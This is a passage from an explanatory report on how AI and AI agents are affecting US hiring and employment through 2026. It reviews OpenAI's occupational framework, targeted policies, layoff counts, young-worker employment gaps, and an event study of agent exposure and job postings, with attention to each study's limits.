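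Evidence that AI has expanded demand for software is weak so far. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared on most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. This may be because the additional apps were poor or people take time to discover them. The study is a limited test of the demand argument because it leaves out software that companies buy or build for themselves and doesn't measure how use responds to price.

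### OpenAI's four groups of jobs

OpenAI combined the two arguments in its AI Jobs Transition Framework, which it published in April 2026 in *Modeling an AI jobs transition*. The framework sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, by asking three questions:

- Can AI do a meaningful share of the occupation's tasks?
- Is a person still central to delivering the work, supervising it or taking responsibility for it?
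- If AI makes the service cheaper, will demand grow enough to absorb the productivity gains?

The first question is about exposure, which *GPTs are GPTs* set out to measure. The second is about the bottleneck and the third about elasticity. The answers put each occupation in one of four groups:

| Group | Share of jobs | Approximate number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | 27 million | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, some bookkeepers |
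| Likely to reorganize | 24% | 36 million | Lawyers, accountants, software developers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | 18 million | Tutors, financial advisers, mental-health counselors |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | Electricians, roofers, many food-service workers |

OpenAI mainly uses examples to explain how it judges whether people are central to a job and whether demand will grow. It considers people central where customers want human contact, institutions need someone to hold accountable, or the work requires physical presence and judgment. It expects demand to grow where a service is now expensive or hard to get. The article gives no elasticities and no rule for scoring either question, so readers can't check why it put an occupation in a particular group.

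OpenAI states that the shares are not predictions of how many jobs will disappear. They have no dates attached, and even in the highest-risk group, employers have to redesign their work, connect AI to existing systems, manage errors and find out whether automation is cheaper than people. Job losses could also exceed the 18%. OpenAI acknowledges that the jobs it expects to be reorganized may need less labor for some activities. A law firm could reorganize and still employ fewer lawyers if demand for contract review barely grows. The growth group depends on demand for human workers, so cheaper tutoring creates jobs for tutors only if families don't choose an AI tutor instead.

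### Policies for particular groups of workers

If AI affects occupations in such different ways, a single policy for all workers would be a poor fit. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for targeted policies that can adapt as the effects become clearer, rather than sweeping intervention.

OpenAI's proposals follow the same approach. For jobs at higher risk, OpenAI suggests early-warning systems, locally designed transition plans and help for workers who have to move. Jobs that are reorganized may need new training, professional standards and staffing rules. In occupations that could grow, governments could encourage AI adoption and prepare more people to enter the field. Exposure scores are an unreliable guide to who is at risk, so to target these policies, OpenAI also wants governments to combine employment data with up-to-date measures of what AI can do and where firms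 use it.

Wage insurance, which Amodei called for in June 2026, could also be targeted. It typically covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Universal basic income, which he proposed alongside it, is the kind of sweeping measure that Brookings argues against.

Many of these measures help people who already have jobs. Anthropic gives its staff shares in the company, tracks which roles are at risk and moves people into new ones, but Wilmers and colleagues concede that none of this directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. Wage insurance would not help graduates who have not yet been hired. Among OpenAI's proposals, new training and staffing rules come closest to helping these graduates, because they could preserve entry-level jobs where people learn the judgment that employers now want.

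## What hiring and employment data show through 2026

If agents displace workers faster than earlier machines did, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. If firms reorganize first and shrink by hiring less, the effects should appear among job seekers, especially first-time ones. National data can test both predictions, but imperfectly.

### The pace compared with computers and the internet

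A common way to measure a change in the occupational mix is to ask what share of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old one. If a town goes from 50% clerks and 50% nurses to 46% clerks and 54% nurses, the change is 4%:

½ × (|46 − 50| + |54 − 50|) = 4

In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale and Brookings examined how the US occupational mix had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, they expected fewer people to be working in the occupations at greatest risk. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* instead describes a broadly stable labor market. The researchers also compared AI with earlier technologies such as computers and the internet, and AI didn't stand out, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don’t Blame AI*.

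This is the most direct test of whether AI is changing the job market faster than earlier technologies did, and the result suggests that it isn't. But the 33 months ended in August 2025, before most of the growth in agent use, so the comparison covers chatbots better than agents. It also can't detect changes within an occupation, such as a firm replacing its junior accountants with senior ones.

Unemployment doesn't suggest mass displacement either. The US rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% could still come true by 2030, but the rate has fallen so far.

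The fall in unemployment is less encouraging than it looks. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) points out that the number of unemployed people dropped by about 0.9 million over the year, while the labor force, which includes everyone working or looking for work, shrank by 1 million. Employment must have fallen by roughly 0.1 million. Those who left the labor force may have retired, gone back to school or given up looking. There is little sign that the number who have given up is growing, since the number who want a job but aren't counted as unemployed fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million.

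### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, up 71% from October, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 20,992 of those cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's number, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, up 160% from the same months of 2025.

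These counts are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. They record plans, some of which run for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and investors may prefer automation to weak sales as an explanation. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast want employers' plans to specify which work AI changes.

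Total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same eleven months, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). AI may have caused a larger share of the cuts, or employers may have started using it to explain cuts they would have made anyway. The counts can also be too low, because companies don't announce the hires they decide not to make.

Claims for unemployment benefits are a better check, since they come from people who have lost jobs and don't depend on the employer's explanation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matched California claims to measures of AI exposure. Through May 2026, it found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations, but it did find a lasting increase among college-educated workers in those occupations, and a sharp one in the San Francisco Bay Area. That could be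 an early effect of AI in the places that adopted it first, but technology firms were also shrinking after their pandemic hiring boom. Benefit claims also miss most new graduates, who usually haven't worked long enough to qualify.

### Fewer jobs for workers in their early twenties

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised it in August 2026 with records through June from ADP, a payroll company whose data cover millions of US workers. They still find no economy-wide displacement, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is now 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

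*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that since November 2022, employment has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that employment fell by 19%.

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19% below

Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

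Firms seem to have produced the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Separations, which include quits and layoffs, contributed less. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Anthropic's own shift away from junior hires fits this pattern.

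Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and list several reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates would open a gap even if AI had no effect. But AI could be a reason for that weak market, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and its size depends more on technical choices once they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

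Some of the divergence also started too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations starting in 2022, but ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November that year. Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap persists when they control for exposure to interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

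Anthropic published a similar but weaker result in March 2026, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. Its "observed exposure" measure counts only tasks that the 2023 scores rate as feasible for an LLM and that people use Claude for enough at work. It gives automated use full weight and augmentation half. The 2023 scores cover 94% of computer and mathematical work, while observed exposure covers 33%.

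Anthropic compared the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with the 30% who had no observed exposure. Unemployment hadn't risen significantly more in the exposed group, though the study could only detect a difference of about one percentage point or more. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, a barely statistically significant drop. Older workers showed no such drop.

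### Slower hiring without a spike in unemployment

Unemployment can rise even when nobody loses a job any faster than before. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month:

- if 25% of unemployed people find work each month, unemployment settles at 3.8%
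- if only 20% do, it settles at 4.8%

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations that are more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations aren't leaving their jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) also finds a larger decline in job finding among highly exposed workers, and a larger decline in how often they switch employers. Those workers increasingly change what they do within the same job, as expected under the argument for reorganization.

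Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, although new graduates should be among the first to suffer from slower hiring. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. Because unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, they compared June to August with the same months in the previous four years. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no college degree. Neither comparison showed a significant increase. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching made the rate nearly two points higher, but it still didn't rise significantly in 2026.

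Most of these results are compatible because the studies count different people. A graduate who hoped to become a financial analyst but manages a restaurant instead is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, suggests that such moves are common. Among graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. If those majors made up a fifth of all graduates, a five-point fall would lower the employment rate for all graduates by only one point, which would be hard to detect in a household survey.

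Fairlie and Wu's result is stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 than against slow deterioration. A gap that widens by a few points a year won't cause a spike in any particular summer, and the four earlier summers used for comparison may already include some of AI's effect.

The findings on unemployment by occupation are harder to reconcile, and it is unclear which estimate is right. Kaymak finds that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, while Anthropic finds no significant difference. An earlier study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which Brookings also describes, found that unemployment rose less for exposed workers. Kaymak's work is the most recent, so timing may explain part of the disagreement. The studies also measure exposure differently, and Anthropic's study could not have detected a rise of less than a percentage point.

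The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people who were never hired, which matches the payroll data.

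The estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs is the gap between actual employment, about 31.9 million, and an extended trend line. It isn't a measured effect of AI, and the paper also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The estimate is also sensitive to the trend. If annual white-collar job growth had been 0.3 percentage points lower after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for about 0.7 million of the missing jobs after seven years.

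### Whether agents are the cause

None of these studies separates agents from other AI. Agents probably can't explain most of the gap among young workers, because it had already reached 15% by July 2025, when agents were still a small part of AI use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) tries to isolate the effect of agents on hiring.

Borri and colleagues start with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of global AI use. AI companies measure use in tokens, or short pieces of text. Borri and colleagues call a token "agentic" if it belongs to a response that ends with the model calling a tool, for example to run code or search a database. The agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 21.5% in December and 76.8% in September 2026.

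The researchers don't know how much each company uses agents, so they infer its exposure from its share price. For each company, they take 26 weeks of stock returns and estimate:

company's return = α + β × growth in agentic tokens + γ × market return + error

A high β means that the stock tends to do better in weeks when agent use grows quickly, after accounting for overall market movements. Investors presumably expect such a company to gain from agents. Companies with a higher β were later more likely to mention AI agents in their financial filings, which suggests that the measure is meaningful, but the relationship is modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in β was associated with a 1.4-percentage-point higher chance of a mention, compared with an average chance of 5.5%.

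A standard deviation measures how much exposure varies among companies. The results compare a company with average exposure to one that is one standard deviation above average, which is more exposed than about 84% of the others if exposure follows a bell curve. They don't show what happens when a company uses a given amount of AI.

Borri and colleagues then matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million US job postings collected by Lightcast. For their main finding, they remeasured each company's exposure every month and compared it with posting growth over the next six months. Growth was 2.11% lower at companies one standard deviation more exposed, after adjusting for industry and company characteristics.

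However, a change in a company's prospects could affect both its share price and its hiring. The researchers therefore added an event study around Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0, a more capable version of its coding agent, on September 29, 2025. They fixed each company's exposure at its level three days before the release, then compared the company's average monthly job postings after the release with its monthly average for July to September.

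In the event study, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.73% lower posting growth over the next six months, with a margin of error from about 1.6% to 7.8%. This estimate covers the 1,394 companies with complete data and adjusts for industry, size, recent performance and other characteristics. Also controlling for exposure to AI in general lowers the estimate to 4.15%, or about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 at an average company. General AI exposure has no significant effect in that comparison, which is the paper's best evidence that agents matter separately.

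The decline spared senior jobs:

| Type of posting | Difference in six-month growth, per standard deviation of exposure |
|---|---|
| Senior titles | −0.4% (not significant) |
| All other titles | −4.5% |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Up to five years of experience | −4.9% |
| Expects use of AI tools | −0.2% (not significant) |
| No such expectation | −5.2% |

"Non-senior" includes many people in the middle of their careers, so this is not clearly the same pattern as in the payroll data. The study shows that senior workers were protected, but it does not show that beginners fared worst. Postings with explicitly junior titles fell by 5.0% and all others by 3.7%, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

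Average advertised wages didn't fall at the more exposed companies, but the average covers only the jobs they still advertised. A company that stops advertising junior jobs raises its average advertised salary without offering anyone more money. Offers for comparable jobs could therefore have fallen even though the average didn't.

### How far the design can be trusted

Job postings can fall while the number of people employed stays the same, because a company may advertise less when fewer of its workers quit. This is a real possibility, since Ahn and Carollo found that exposed workers switch jobs less often.

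The exposure measure also reflects investors' guesses. Six months of weekly returns gives a noisy estimate for any single company, but random noise would usually make the measured effect too small, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result. A systematic error would be more serious. For example, investors might favor companies that are about to cut costs for other reasons.

The event study's most important assumption is that postings at more and less exposed companies would have grown at similar rates without the release. Borri and colleagues checked each month from January 2024 and found no significant difference before the release. That supports the assumption, but the monthly estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for October 2025, the first month after the release, is about four percentage points in either direction, nearly as large as the estimated six-month effect.

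The test also can't rule out the effects of another shock at the same time. The federal government was shut down in October 2025, which could have affected hiring at some companies more than others. Comparing companies within the same industry removes part of this problem, but two healthcare companies, for example, can depend on federal money to very different degrees.

The pattern of declines across industries and occupations is hard to explain by what agents can do. The estimate for high technology and telecom is small and statistically insignificant, although a clear decline would be expected there if coding agents were replacing workers. The largest estimated decline is in health, at 6.7%. The estimated decline was 2.8% in production, transportation and material moving jobs, slightly more than the 2.3% in management, business, science and arts jobs, even though the agents of 2025 couldn't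 drive or load trucks. Postings also didn't fall significantly more in occupations with high exposure scores. Borri and colleagues conclude that those scores are poor predictors of how hiring responds to agents. Another explanation is that β partly identifies companies that were going to hire less in all kinds of jobs, for reasons that had little to do with what agents can do.
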